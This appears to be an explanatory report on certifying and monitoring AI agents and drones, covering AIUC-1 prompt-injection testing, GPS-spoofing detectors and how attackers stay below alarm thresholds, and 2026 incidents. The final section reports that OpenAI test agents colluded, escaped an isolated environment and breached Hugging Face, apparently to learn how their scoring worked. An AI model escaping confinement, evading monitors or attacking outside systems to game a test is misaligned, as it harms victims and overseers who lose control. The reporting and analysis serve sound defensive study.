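Human approval before a sensitive action is an optional control, as is a way for users to stop the agent mid-task. Two refund agents could therefore hold the same certificate even if only one needs an employee's approval before it pays.

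According to Limebear, certification usually takes four to eight weeks, whereas a Common Criteria evaluation takes months to years. It involves these steps:

1. The supplier defines which agent it wants to certify and finds out which controls are missing.
2. The supplier adds them. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, explains that AIUC's own team helps with this.
3. AIUC attacks the agent in its production environment with prompt injections and attempts to leak data or misuse tools.
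4. An accredited auditor examines the evidence. Sensiba, another audit firm, says that this includes production code, configuration and logs.
5. AIUC reviews the results and issues a certificate, which is valid for 12 months.

AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and an auditor repeats the full audit every year. AIUC can also update the standard each quarter. This schedule suits AI agents much better than a one-time certificate for a single version, because the agents and the attacks on them change quickly.

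A supplier can still replace the agent's model the day after a test. AIUC-1 requires suppliers to define which changes need formal approval. Its examples include a new model and any change that moves performance on the supplier's evaluations by 10% in either direction. Security can decline seriously without reaching that threshold. If the attack success rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, attackers succeed ten times as often, but a supplier that tracks the share of attacks resisted would see it fall only from 99.5% to 95%, a change of less than 10%.

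The consequences of a failed quarterly test are also unclear. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC has published no procedure or grace period for handling a failure. Mindgard sells attack tests for AI systems, so it has an interest in making buyers worry about failing one, but a buyer can check this with the auditor.

### How many attacks may succeed

The requirements and controls in the July 2026 release contain no maximum attack success rate. They require the supplier to have the agent tested at least every three months, record the results and fix what the testers find. The chain should ask how the evaluators decide that an agent has passed.

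Limebear writes that the tests produce pass and fail rates for each category of risk and that the supplier receives a full report. For ElevenLabs, he gives the number of tests, 5,835 in 14 categories, but not the results. The total alone doesn't show whether no attacks succeeded, or 1% (about 58), or 5% (about 292). Mindgard points out that the scenarios include many versions of the same kind of attack, so even if no attacks succeeded, the result would prove less than the total suggests.

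A single pass mark has drawbacks. An agent that only looks up opening hours can tolerate more successful attacks than one that pays refunds, and a supplier who knows the mark may train its agent only to pass that test. Neither drawback justifies withholding the results from buyers. AIUC suggests that banks collect the test methods, acceptance criteria, limitations and results for their riskier uses of AI. The chain could ask an AIUC-1 holder for the same information.

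### What certified companies disclose

UiPath sells software that companies use to automate office work and build their own agents. TechIntelPro's *UiPath Achieves First AIUC-1 Certification for AI Agent Security* (2026) lists the UiPath products whose agents are covered: Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot. Tarre's *UiPath secures landmark AIUC-1 certification for AI agents* (2026) mentions more than 2,000 risk scenarios, well under half the number of tests for ElevenLabs. Buyers can't tell from these totals which company's agents faced harder tests.

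The public register gives even less information. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) describes the company and the standard in general terms and gives a date in February 2026. It doesn't list the agents, model versions or tools that the audit covered, or give the number of attacks that succeeded.

If the chain builds a refund agent with UiPath's software, UiPath's certificate doesn't show that the chain has set the refund limit correctly. AIUC agrees that a provider's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

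The chain could have its own agent certified. Limebear reports that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, got a voice agent built on ElevenLabs' platform certified in four weeks, and that configuring the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. He says the platform already meets up to 75% of the requirements. Certification may have been quick because the platform is well prepared or because the examination is undemanding, and test results would help show which.

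Other holders include Intercom, for its customer service agent Fin, and Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help auditors. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported in November that BlackLine had obtained the certificate for its financial software. Some certified companies also helped write the rules, including UiPath and ElevenLabs, which Mindgard names as technical contributors.

AIUC makes different claims to different audiences. In Fieldguide's announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Two months later, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification shows that specified criteria have been met and should not imply a guarantee of safety. The chain should rely on the second description.

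Agents without a certificate often come with even less information. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey by researchers from MIT, Cambridge and other universities, examined what developers had published about 30 prominent agents. It found no results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party tests for 23. A developer may test an agent thoroughly without publishing anything, but a buyer can't know that. An AIUC-1 certificate at least shows that somebody outside the supplier has tested the agent by attacking it.

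### One company in several roles

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser considers the certificate useful evidence that somebody has tested controls specific to agents, but he objects to how the scheme is organised. He points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which agent to certify. The supplier also decides which tools and data the audit covers. It could have a version certified that only reads e-mails, then sell the chain one that also pays refunds.

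The supplier also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser observes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have damaged confidence in SOC 2, a widely used report on how a service company protects its customers' data. Common Criteria laboratories have a similar incentive, but a national body reviews their work. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1 and reviews their work.

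Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He credits the security researcher Zack Korman with arguing that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps suppliers close gaps before it tests them. If it then finds many faults in the repaired agent, it is also criticising its own advice.

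Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents.

The strength of this reply depends on how much of a loss AIUC bears. According to Mindgard, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. A partner company issues the policies and pays the claims, while AIUC sets the prices and earns a commission, which may include a bonus when claims are low. Suppose customers pay $1 million in premiums, and AIUC keeps 15%, plus another 5% in a year with few claims. If a hijacked agent causes a $3 million claim, the insurer pays it and AIUC loses its $50,000 bonus. These amounts are invented, but under any contract of this type AIUC would bear only a small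 part of a large loss.

The founders' argument is partly right, because the insurer has a strong reason to check AIUC's work. If certified agents caused many claims, the insurer could raise its prices or end the partnership, and AIUC would lose much more than a bonus. The credit rating agencies had no such partner paying for their mistakes. But an insurer learns only about losses that somebody notices and claims for. If an attacker copies the chain's customer list and nobody finds out, the theft won't appear in the insurer's figures.

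AIUC could settle part of the dispute by publishing how it shares losses with the insurer, how many agents failed their tests, and how many certificates it has withdrawn. If nearly every applicant passes, that could be because AIUC helps them prepare or because it is too lenient, so outsiders would also need to attack a random sample of certified agents and compare their results with AIUC's.

Insurance claims would be the most direct evidence, but they will take a long time to accumulate. Suppose 4% of uncertified agents cause a claim each year and certification halves that to 2%. A study would need to follow about 1,100 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups would also have to do similar work, since companies may insure their riskiest agents first.

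AIUC acknowledges some of these problems. It tells the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence". The repeated evaluations that missed the flaw in Infineon's chips are an example of such confidence.

The scheme's governance may also be changing. CPA Practice Advisor reported that in October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that governs SOC 2, joined with AIUC to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. If the AICPA gains a say in who may audit and how, AIUC will no longer be the only authority over the auditors, but that alone would not separate the tests from the insurance.

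### A claim-by-claim assessment of a gateway

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves private test facilities to assess products using its Principles Based Assurance method. Assessors judge each of a product's security claims as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption.

In November 2026, the British company FIOR announced the assessment result for its AI Gateway, which sits between AI agents and a company's other systems. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that the security firm NCC Group examined 72 claims and found none unmet and none that rested on an assumption. One was in doubt because FIOR had not shown that people with disabilities could install, use and maintain the product securely.

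The gateway gives every agent a cryptographic identity tied to the hardware it runs on. When an agent requests an action, the gateway checks the request against the company's rules, such as limits on scope, frequency or time, and blocks any request that breaks a rule. It also signs a record of each action so that later changes are detectable.

The assessment covers how FIOR develops, builds, distributes and maintains the gateway, and its logging and data protection. It also covers whether the gateway can protect itself against common attacks. It doesn't establish that every advertised security function works or that the gateway stops every harmful action by an agent, and it doesn't examine the agents.

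Suppose the pharmacy chain puts its refund agent behind the gateway and allows refunds of up to 50 euros. An attacker's e-mail persuades the agent to refund 40 euros for an order that never existed. The gateway lets the request through because it comes from the right agent and is within the limit, so the chain would lose the money even if all 72 claims were true.

A buyer learns more from the separate verdicts than from a total score. With 71 of 72 claims met, FIOR could advertise a score of 98.6%. The score would be the same if the one doubtful claim were that nobody can forge an agent's identity, though that would be a much worse problem for most buyers.

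Buyers can also use the published report to check the supplier's marketing. FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's organisation, but Biometric Update found that the report documents outgoing connections to a control service hosted by FIOR. The report doesn't specify what data these connections carry. They may have a harmless purpose, such as software updates, but the chain can now ask FIOR about them.

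The product may carry the label "Cyber Resilience Assessed", but the result is officially not a certification. It applies only to version 26.2 of the gateway, and later versions need a new assessment. FIOR's founder said the process took less than six months. At that pace, a supplier who releases a new version every quarter would always be selling an unassessed version.

### Standards from official bodies

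Public authorities and standards organisations have mostly written processes and lists of controls. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets a process for managing AI. An accredited body can certify that a company manages its AI systems in an orderly way, but it doesn't test any agent by attacking it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for this certificate as well as AIUC-1, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the company manages AI, while AIUC-1 covers the agent itself.

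In the US, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives guidance on a process but offers no certificate. NIST also published a draft profile in 2025 that applies its cybersecurity framework to AI, and began adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents. In 2026, it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry standards for secure agents. None of this work gives an agent a grade or sets a maximum attack success rate. Mindgard expects a NIST standard for agents, if one appears, would strongly influence federal agencies and could compete with AIUC-1.

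ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published EN 304 223, a baseline for the security of AI models and systems. It is based on a UK government code of practice and sets out 13 principles, from secure design to the safe disposal of data and models. The baseline is a list of controls, so an assessor can check whether a supplier has considered prompt injection or keeps an inventory of its components, but it doesn't specify how well an agent must resist an attack.

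California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how involved outside evaluators were in assessing those risks. The law sets no numerical security requirement, and it applies to developers of the underlying models, so the supplier of an ordinary refund agent has no duties under it.

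The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. It requires products to meet a list of security requirements, such as having no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, and manufacturers to have a process for handling flaws found later. Its numbers are mostly deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This is much clearer than the "reasonable timeframe" for fixing flaws in cars, but it covers only reporting, and the repair may take longer. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The act would cover an agent that the chain installs on its own computers, but generally not one that exists only as an online service.

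Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. The chain's refund agent would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants would. Article 15 lists attacks that suppliers must address where appropriate, including manipulated training data and adversarial examples, but doesn't specify how resistant a system must be. For most high-risk uses, the supplier assesses its own compliance, and no outside body issues a certificate.

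The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to supply the details. Once the European Commission formally accepts the finished standard, authorities will presume that a supplier who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. A high-risk system that meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act will also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety rules. Once the duties apply, the instructions for a high-risk system must state the level of cybersecurity that the supplier tested it for and that users can expect. The act doesn't prescribe a unit, so one supplier could give an attack success rate and another could name the standard it followed.

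## Detecting attacks on vehicles in use, and what reassures their users

The pharmacy chain can't tell from a certificate whether somebody is attacking one of its drones this afternoon. For that, it needs behavioural monitoring, which means watching what a system does in use and raising an alarm when the system breaks a rule or departs from its usual pattern. The law already requires car makers to be able to detect attacks on vehicles on the road, but it doesn't set a minimum detection rate or a maximum number of false alarms.

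### Three monitors on one drone

Suppose an attacker stands near the drone's route with a transmitter that imitates GPS satellites, a technique called spoofing. Once the drone's receiver has locked on to the forged signal, she slowly shifts its calculated position east. The autopilot steers west to correct the error, as it would after a gust of wind. The control room's map still shows the drone on its route while it is actually flying towards her garden.

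A rule monitor compares the drone's behaviour with written limits, such as staying within 50 metres of its route. A forged position that jumped 300 metres in a second would break that rule. The slow shift breaks no rule, because the monitor checks the same forged position that the autopilot uses. According to *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012), a monitor that looks for forbidden patterns usually has a very low false alarm rate but detects only known attacks. Automatic checks of a system's settings have the same weakness.

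A monitor can learn from past flights what is normal, such as the usual strength of the GPS signal. It might raise an alarm whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations from the average. Forged signals are often stronger than real ones, so this could expose an attacker unless she adjusts her transmitter. But the monitor would raise many false alarms. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about 0.3% of harmless ones fall outside the limits, so a drone that takes one reading per second would produce about ten false alarms an hour. An attacker may also be able to train the monitor to treat her activity as normal, as Axelsson warns of such systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

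A physics monitor checks whether the sensor readings are consistent with each other. The drone's accelerometers and gyroscopes register its movement without any radio signal, so they record the turn to the west that the GPS position does not show. The monitor can work without a list of known attacks, but only if it has a second source of information that the attacker can't forge.

### From a residual to an alarm

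Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), describe the general method for industrial plants. On the drone, it could work as follows:

1. Every second, the monitor adds the movement that the accelerometers and gyroscopes registered to the last GPS position. The result is the predicted position.
2. It subtracts the predicted position from the new GPS position. The difference is the residual, r.
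3. It adds the size of the residual to a running total S, deducts an allowance a for ordinary measurement error, and never lets the total fall below zero. The new total is therefore max(0, S + |r| − a).
4. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h.

Engineers call this running total CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. In the example below, the allowance is 1 metre, the threshold is 5 metres, and the attacker shifts the position by 2 metres per second from the fourth second on. For simplicity, the table leaves out measurement errors during the attack.

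| Second | Residual | Running total | Forged shift so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 2 | 1.3 m | 0.3 m | 0 m |
| 3 | 0.6 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 | 2 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| 5 | 2 m | 2 m | 4 m |
| 6 | 2 m | 3 m | 6 m |
| 7 | 2 m | 4 m | 8 m |
| 8 | 2 m | 5 m | 10 m |
| 9 | 2 m | 6 m (alarm) | 12 m |

The alarm comes after six seconds of attack, when the drone is about 12 metres off its route. With a higher threshold of 20 metres, the alarm would come after 21 seconds, with the drone 42 metres off. With a lower threshold of 2 metres, it would come after three seconds, with the drone 6 metres off, but three gusty seconds with residuals of 1.7 metres would then trigger a false alarm.

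*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) chooses the threshold by weighing the damage an attacker can do before the alarm against the cost of false alarms. Suppose every alarm makes the drone land at once, and the chain pays 50 euros for a van to collect it. At 1,000 false alarms per attack, that comes to 50,000 euros. A higher threshold that cuts them to 100 would save 45,000 euros per attack. It is worthwhile unless the longer delay in detection adds more than that to the expected damage.

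A simpler monitor would raise an alarm only if a single residual exceeded, say, 3 metres. It would never detect the attack in the table. Urbina and colleagues found that the vast majority of earlier studies used such tests. In an experiment at a small water treatment plant, they made a pump's status signal read "off" while the pump was still running. Only the running total detected this, although both tests had the same false alarm probability of 1%.

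### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let p be the share of flight hours with an attack, d the share of attacked hours in which the monitor raises an alarm, and f the share of other hours in which it does so. The probability that an alarm is real is then

p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f).

Suppose an attack occurs in one flight hour in a million, the monitor detects 99% of attacks, and its false alarm rate is 0.1% an hour. A million flight hours would then produce about one real alarm and 1,000 false ones. Detecting every attack would barely change this ratio. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million hours for half of the alarms to be real.

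If the chain's 200 drones each fly ten hours a day, the control room gets two false alarms a day and faces an attack about once every 500 days. When an attack comes, the person on duty will probably have already dismissed hundreds of alarms.

Axelsson worked through the same problem for an office network that writes a million log entries a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries. If a monitor detects every intrusion and raises a false alarm for one in 100,000 harmless entries, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it detects 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real, so the share of real alarms depends much more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate.

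People would probably also stop responding if half of the alarms were false. There were no experiments on this in computer security at the time, so Axelsson relied on research from settings such as power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most operators would have completely lost faith in a device with that many false alarms. He also mentions advice from 1948 for burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are more used to false alarms.

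A supplier can measure d and f, but p depends on where the buyer flies. Near a border where one flight hour in a thousand involves forged signals, about half of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Beznosov quotes Axelsson's advice to judge the false alarm rate against the number of intrusions one expects to detect. By that standard, a false alarm rate of 0.1% is excellent near the border but useless over farmland, where forged signals are rare.

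The chain could require two monitors to agree before anybody has to act. If each has a false alarm rate of 0.1% an hour and their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm in the same hour once in a million hours, and together they will still detect 98% of attacks. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because a thunderstorm can disturb the GPS signal and shake the drone at the same time. The two monitors may also miss the same attacks.

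### What recorded attacks can show

Researchers who develop monitors for cars often test them on ROAD, a set of recordings from the internal network of a real car on a test stand. *CANMentor* (2026), which uses ROAD to evaluate a new monitor, reports 12 recordings without an attack (about three hours in total) and 33 recordings of attacks (about 30 minutes). Some attacks flood the network with random messages. Others target a single function, for example by making the speedometer show its maximum or switching off the reversing light.

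Three hours of testing are far too few to show that a monitor's false alarm rate is low enough for a fleet. If a monitor raised no false alarm in that time, its true rate could still be as high as one an hour, at 95% confidence. To show a rate of at most one in a million hours, a tester would need three million hours without a false alarm. The chain's drones would take more than four years to fly that many, but a manufacturer with 100,000 connected cars that each drive one hour a day would accumulate them in a month. Manufacturers can therefore establish this figure much more easily than researchers, and a regulator could ask them for it.

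The detection rate is also uncertain. A monitor that detected the attacks in all 33 recordings could have a true rate as low as 91%, even if the recordings were independent and typical of real attacks.

Attacks also make up about a seventh of the recorded time. If a tester divided the recordings into sections of equal length, and a monitor detected 99% of the attacked sections and raised a false alarm in 0.1% of the others, more than 99% of its alarms would be correct. On the road, where attacks are rare, nearly all of its alarms could be false. The share of correct alarms is therefore useful to a buyer only if the supplier also states how common attacks were in the test.

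Attackers may want to trigger false alarms. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026), which also uses ROAD, considers this as well as attempts to avoid detection. An attacker could set off the chain's monitor every day for a month and wait for the staff to switch it off.

Experiments with drones rely heavily on simulation. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025), a simulated drone flies normally for 100 seconds, and then its estimated position drifts towards a false one over 50 time steps. The forged signals match the real ones in strength and timing, so checking for suspicious signals doesn't help. The paper's monitor estimates how long ago the statistical pattern of the drone's data last changed, and raises an alarm if the change was recent.

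An attacker with a single transmitter can shift the positions of all the drones in a swarm together, so their formation looks intact. But her transmitter is much closer than the satellites, so its signal reaches the drones with slightly different delays than real signals would, and a monitor can test for this difference. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) calculates how strong this evidence is. Doubling the transmitter's distance cuts the test's measure of evidence to a quarter, and a 300-metre swarm provides about 123 times as much evidence as a 90-metre one. The attacker can evade the test beyond a certain distance, so a detection rate for this monitor means little unless the supplier also states the swarm's size and the transmitter's distance.

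### An attacker who knows the threshold

When Urbina and colleagues tried random attacks on their water plant, the running total detected every one. They did not consider this strong evidence, because attacks that a monitor will detect are very easy to create. As with defences for image recognition and AI agents, the result depends on whether the attacker has adapted to the defence.

The attacker could delay or avoid the alarm by using a slower shift. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026), a study of forged satellite time signals, gives a formula for the delay when the residual has a constant size z. The alarm comes after h / (z − a) measurements, rounded down, plus one, where h is the threshold and a is the allowance. With the drone's threshold of 5 metres and allowance of 1 metre, a shift of 2 metres per second triggers the alarm after 6 seconds and 12 metres. At 1.5 metres per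 second, the alarm comes after 11 seconds and 16.5 metres, at 1.1 metres per second it comes after 51 seconds and 56 metres, and at 1 metre per second or less it never comes.

An attacker who knows both settings does best by using up the threshold once and then staying within the allowance. In T seconds, she can shift the drone by at most h + a · T without an alarm, which is 65 metres in one minute and 305 metres in five. The running total doesn't detect this attack, but it limits the damage more than the simpler monitor, whose limit of 3 metres per residual would let her shift the drone by 180 metres in one minute and 900 in five.

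Physical experiments suggest that the limit can be tight. In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017), to avoid detection an attacker had to keep a forged shift in a robot's position below 2 centimetres and a change in its speed below 6 millimetres per second. The robot's control software also prevented the effects from building up over time. The researchers concluded that an attacker could not do significant harm while staying below these limits.

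But the harm from an undetected attack isn't always limited. *Detection of Network and Sensor Cyber-Attacks in Platoons of Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) simulated cars that follow one another closely and exchange data. One undetected attack made two cars collide at a low relative speed. Better knowledge of the system would have allowed tighter detection thresholds and reduced the harm. Another attack, which increased gradually, left no trace in the signal that the monitor checked and caused a high-speed crash. The study concluded that this kind of attack can do unlimited harm.

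In the drone example, the forged shift keeps growing because each prediction starts from the last GPS position, which is already wrong. A camera that recognises landmarks could stop this. If it locates the drone to within 20 metres, the attacker can't push the drone much further than that, however long she takes. Researchers at Cranfield University have developed navigation software of this type, which combines camera images with data from motion sensors. The *Final Report* (2024) of TAS-S, a British research project on the security of autonomous systems, describes the software's detection of forged GPS signals as robust.

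The defender can also make the detection threshold harder to exploit by changing it at random from one period to the next, as *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes. A loose threshold raises few false alarms, while a strict one limits what an attacker can do undetected. Because the attacker doesn't know which is in use, she has to assume the strict one or risk detection.

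### The greatest undetected deviation as a metric

Urbina and colleagues propose measuring security by the damage an undetected attacker can do. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, a poster on the same research, plots this damage against the average time between false alarms. If two monitors raise false alarms equally often, the better one lets an undetected attacker do less damage. A supplier can't improve its position on this graph just by lowering the alarm threshold, because false alarms would become more frequent.

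For the drone, the supplier could state that an attacker who forges GPS signals can move it by at most 65 metres in a minute without setting off a monitor that raises one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours. The chain could use this figure directly to plan flights, since a shift of 65 metres may be acceptable over farmland but not next to a motorway, and a shorter flight gives the attacker less time. Unlike most measures that suppliers advertise, the figure assumes that the attacker knows how the monitor works, so it still holds if she finds out.

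The figure doesn't indicate how likely an attack is, and it covers only the sensors that the supplier assumed an attacker could forge. An attacker who takes over the flight computer may be able to switch the monitor off. Like a count of off-route flights, the figure misses data theft. Measuring the false alarm rate also requires much longer tests than researchers usually run. The example on the poster stops at 150 minutes between false alarms, while the chain would need closer to a million hours.

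### Who people trust

A monitor may improve security without making anyone feel safer. In October and November 2022, Lancaster University researchers surveyed 429 members of the customer panel of National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways. TAS-S reports that 57% opposed connected and automated vehicles for business and commercial use, and about three in five were concerned about self-driving vehicles maintaining major roads. The panel members didn't trust any business or public body to ensure that such vehicles were safe. In the focus groups, one participant asked, "Who's gonna want to make sure we're all safe and secure?" The panel members had chosen to join a panel about roads, so their views may differ from the general public's.

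Researchers at Cranfield used a separate questionnaire to look for characteristics of people who trust autonomous systems. More than 300 people answered questions about their personality, age, sex, education and tendency to see machines as human. None of these correlated significantly with trust in the systems. Only experience of such systems and trust in regulators and manufacturers did. The researchers suggest that people who have never used a system judge it by the organisations behind it. If so, a monitor run by a company that people distrust is unlikely to reassure them, however low its false alarm rate.

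### A rating before the attack and a response after it

*Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an online study by Cardiff University and partners in Japan in which participants watched an animation of a ride in a self-driving car. Beforehand, they read a review of the car with star ratings for ten features. One was "cyber readiness", the car's ability to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. Different groups saw this rated 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 out of 5, in otherwise identical reviews. After several uneventful encounters with a bus, the dashboard malfunctioned, and participants learned that a cyber attack had caused it. They then read four statements describing either a good or a bad response by the company.

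The table shows average trust in the car on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Participants | After reading the review | After the attack and a good response | After the attack and a bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, first experiment (163) | 80 | 44 | 25 |
| UK, second experiment (155) | 76 | 38 | 26 |
| Japan, second experiment (155) | 66 | 44 | 28 |

Trust fell sharply in all groups. A good response limited the fall, and the rating mattered less. In the first experiment, a higher rating raised initial trust in the company but not in the car. Participants ranked cyber readiness last among the ten features, and some commented that they hadn't understood the word "cyber". In the second experiment, the researchers added a short definition of each feature. Cyber readiness rose to fifth place, and a higher rating increased initial trust in the car in both countries. After participants learned of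 the attack, but before they read about the response, those who had seen the highest rating still trusted the car about 6 points more than the others did.

These results suggest that handling an attack well reassures users more than advertising a high rating. Monitoring can help a company respond, since the company can't tell customers about an attack it hasn't noticed. But the study compared ratings and responses, not monitors, so it doesn't show that monitoring itself reassures people. The participants also watched the ride on a computer, and passengers in a real car might react more strongly.

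### Trust that matches performance

The ratings in the Cardiff study were invented, and the car behaved identically for everyone. In the second experiment, participants who saw a higher rating still trusted the car more at first. A company could gain the same trust with a rating that has no connection to security.

Researchers call trust calibrated if it matches how reliable a system is. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people adjust their trust to what they observe. Trust builds slowly while a system works and falls quickly after a failure. In a simulator study by Lim and colleagues (2024), trust recovered only partly after a cyber attack, although the system was once again working without errors. The Cardiff participants trusted the car less when it overtook the bus than when it stayed behind, even though both manoeuvres were legal.

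This adjustment works reasonably well for driving skill, which passengers can observe on every trip, but badly for security. Passengers may trust a vehicle more after years without an attack, although those years are no evidence that it could resist one.

Reassurance about security is justified only if a less secure system would provide less of it. The chain could apply this test to its monitor by staging attacks. On randomly chosen days, testers could feed forged positions into a drone over a test site without warning the control room, and record whether the staff noticed and how long it took. If the staff detected all 59 of 59 staged attacks, the chain could claim with 95% confidence that they detect at least 95% of attacks of that kind. This would give customers a reason for trust that a year without alarms can't provide.

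### What a security indicator should show

A green light that means "secure" would be almost worthless, because it would almost always be right even if it weren't connected to anything. If one hour in a million included an attack, a light that was always green would be correct in the other 999,999. Axelsson similarly points out that when there is no alarm, there is nearly always no attack, whatever the monitor's detection rate.

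A red light, by contrast, would nearly always be a false alarm. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% an hour, a passenger who rides in a monitored car for an hour a day would see a false alarm about once every three years and a real attack less than once in 2,700 years. Some passengers who saw the light would panic or try to take control at a dangerous moment.

A less misleading indicator would show what the monitor has checked, for example "position confirmed by camera 2 seconds ago". If the check fails, the display should show how the vehicle is responding, such as by slowing down or navigating without GPS. Such a response does little harm if the alarm is false, so the vehicle can start it before anybody has investigated. The control room needs more detail, including the size of the residual, the sensors involved and the number of recent false alarms on the same route. It should also be obvious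 when the monitor isn't working, because otherwise people may take the absence of alarms to mean that there are no attacks.

The person watching the display also needs protection from unfair blame. *Trust Me?* (McGarry, 2021) describes a workshop with 22 experts, where one participant cited research that people tend to blame the human overseer when an autonomous system makes a mistake. An employee who dismisses a real alarm after a thousand false ones may therefore take the blame for a poorly chosen alarm threshold.

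### The cost to privacy

A monitor has to collect data, some of it sensitive. The records of a pharmacy chain's delivery drone can reveal who receives medicine, how often, and when they are at home. Camera images may also show neighbours who have never ordered anything. If the chain stores this data to investigate possible attacks, it creates a new target for attackers, like the location data of electric cars that was accessible on the internet.

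Customers' willingness to accept this isn't good evidence that they understand the risk. One expert in McGarry's workshop expected that many people would let a drone "take all your data" if it delivered in an hour instead of a day, and pointed out that nobody reads the terms and conditions. This is only one expert's opinion, but it suggests that a ticked box shouldn't count as informed consent.

The three kinds of monitor differ in how much data they need to store. A rule monitor can check a reading against a limit and discard it immediately. The physics monitor needs only the last position, the latest movement and the running total, all of which it can calculate on board. A learned monitor needs many recorded flights for training, and more whenever routes or seasons change, although it may not need camera images or customers' names.

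The chain could also have each drone overwrite its recordings after ten minutes and save them only when an alarm occurs. With two alarms a day, it would keep 20 minutes out of 2,000 flight hours. An attacker who stays below the threshold triggers no alarm, though, so the recording that could expose her is overwritten ten minutes later. Keeping the residuals for several months, without images or addresses, would preserve some of that evidence. But an investigator who wants to know where the drone really went would need its route, which would reveal a customer's address.

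## Monitoring AI agents in use: the incidents of 2026

A monitor on an AI agent has to look for attackers outside the company, as a monitor on a delivery drone does, but it also has to watch the agent itself, which may break into somebody else's computers while working on an ordinary task. In 2026, OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and to an Australian government website.

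Both cases left enough dated records to calculate two measures. The time to detect runs from the start of a breach until the responsible party learns of it. The time to notify runs from then until the responsible party tells the victim.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. METR, which evaluates AI models, later investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. The agents seem to have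 attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to agents in an earlier run of the test and let the run continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and they rebuild it. |
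| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face. |
| 13 July | Agents copy Hugging Face's source code. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alarm about unusual activity in the company's own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the test. |
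| 20 July | OpenAI recognises the link and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model that was mainly responsible. |

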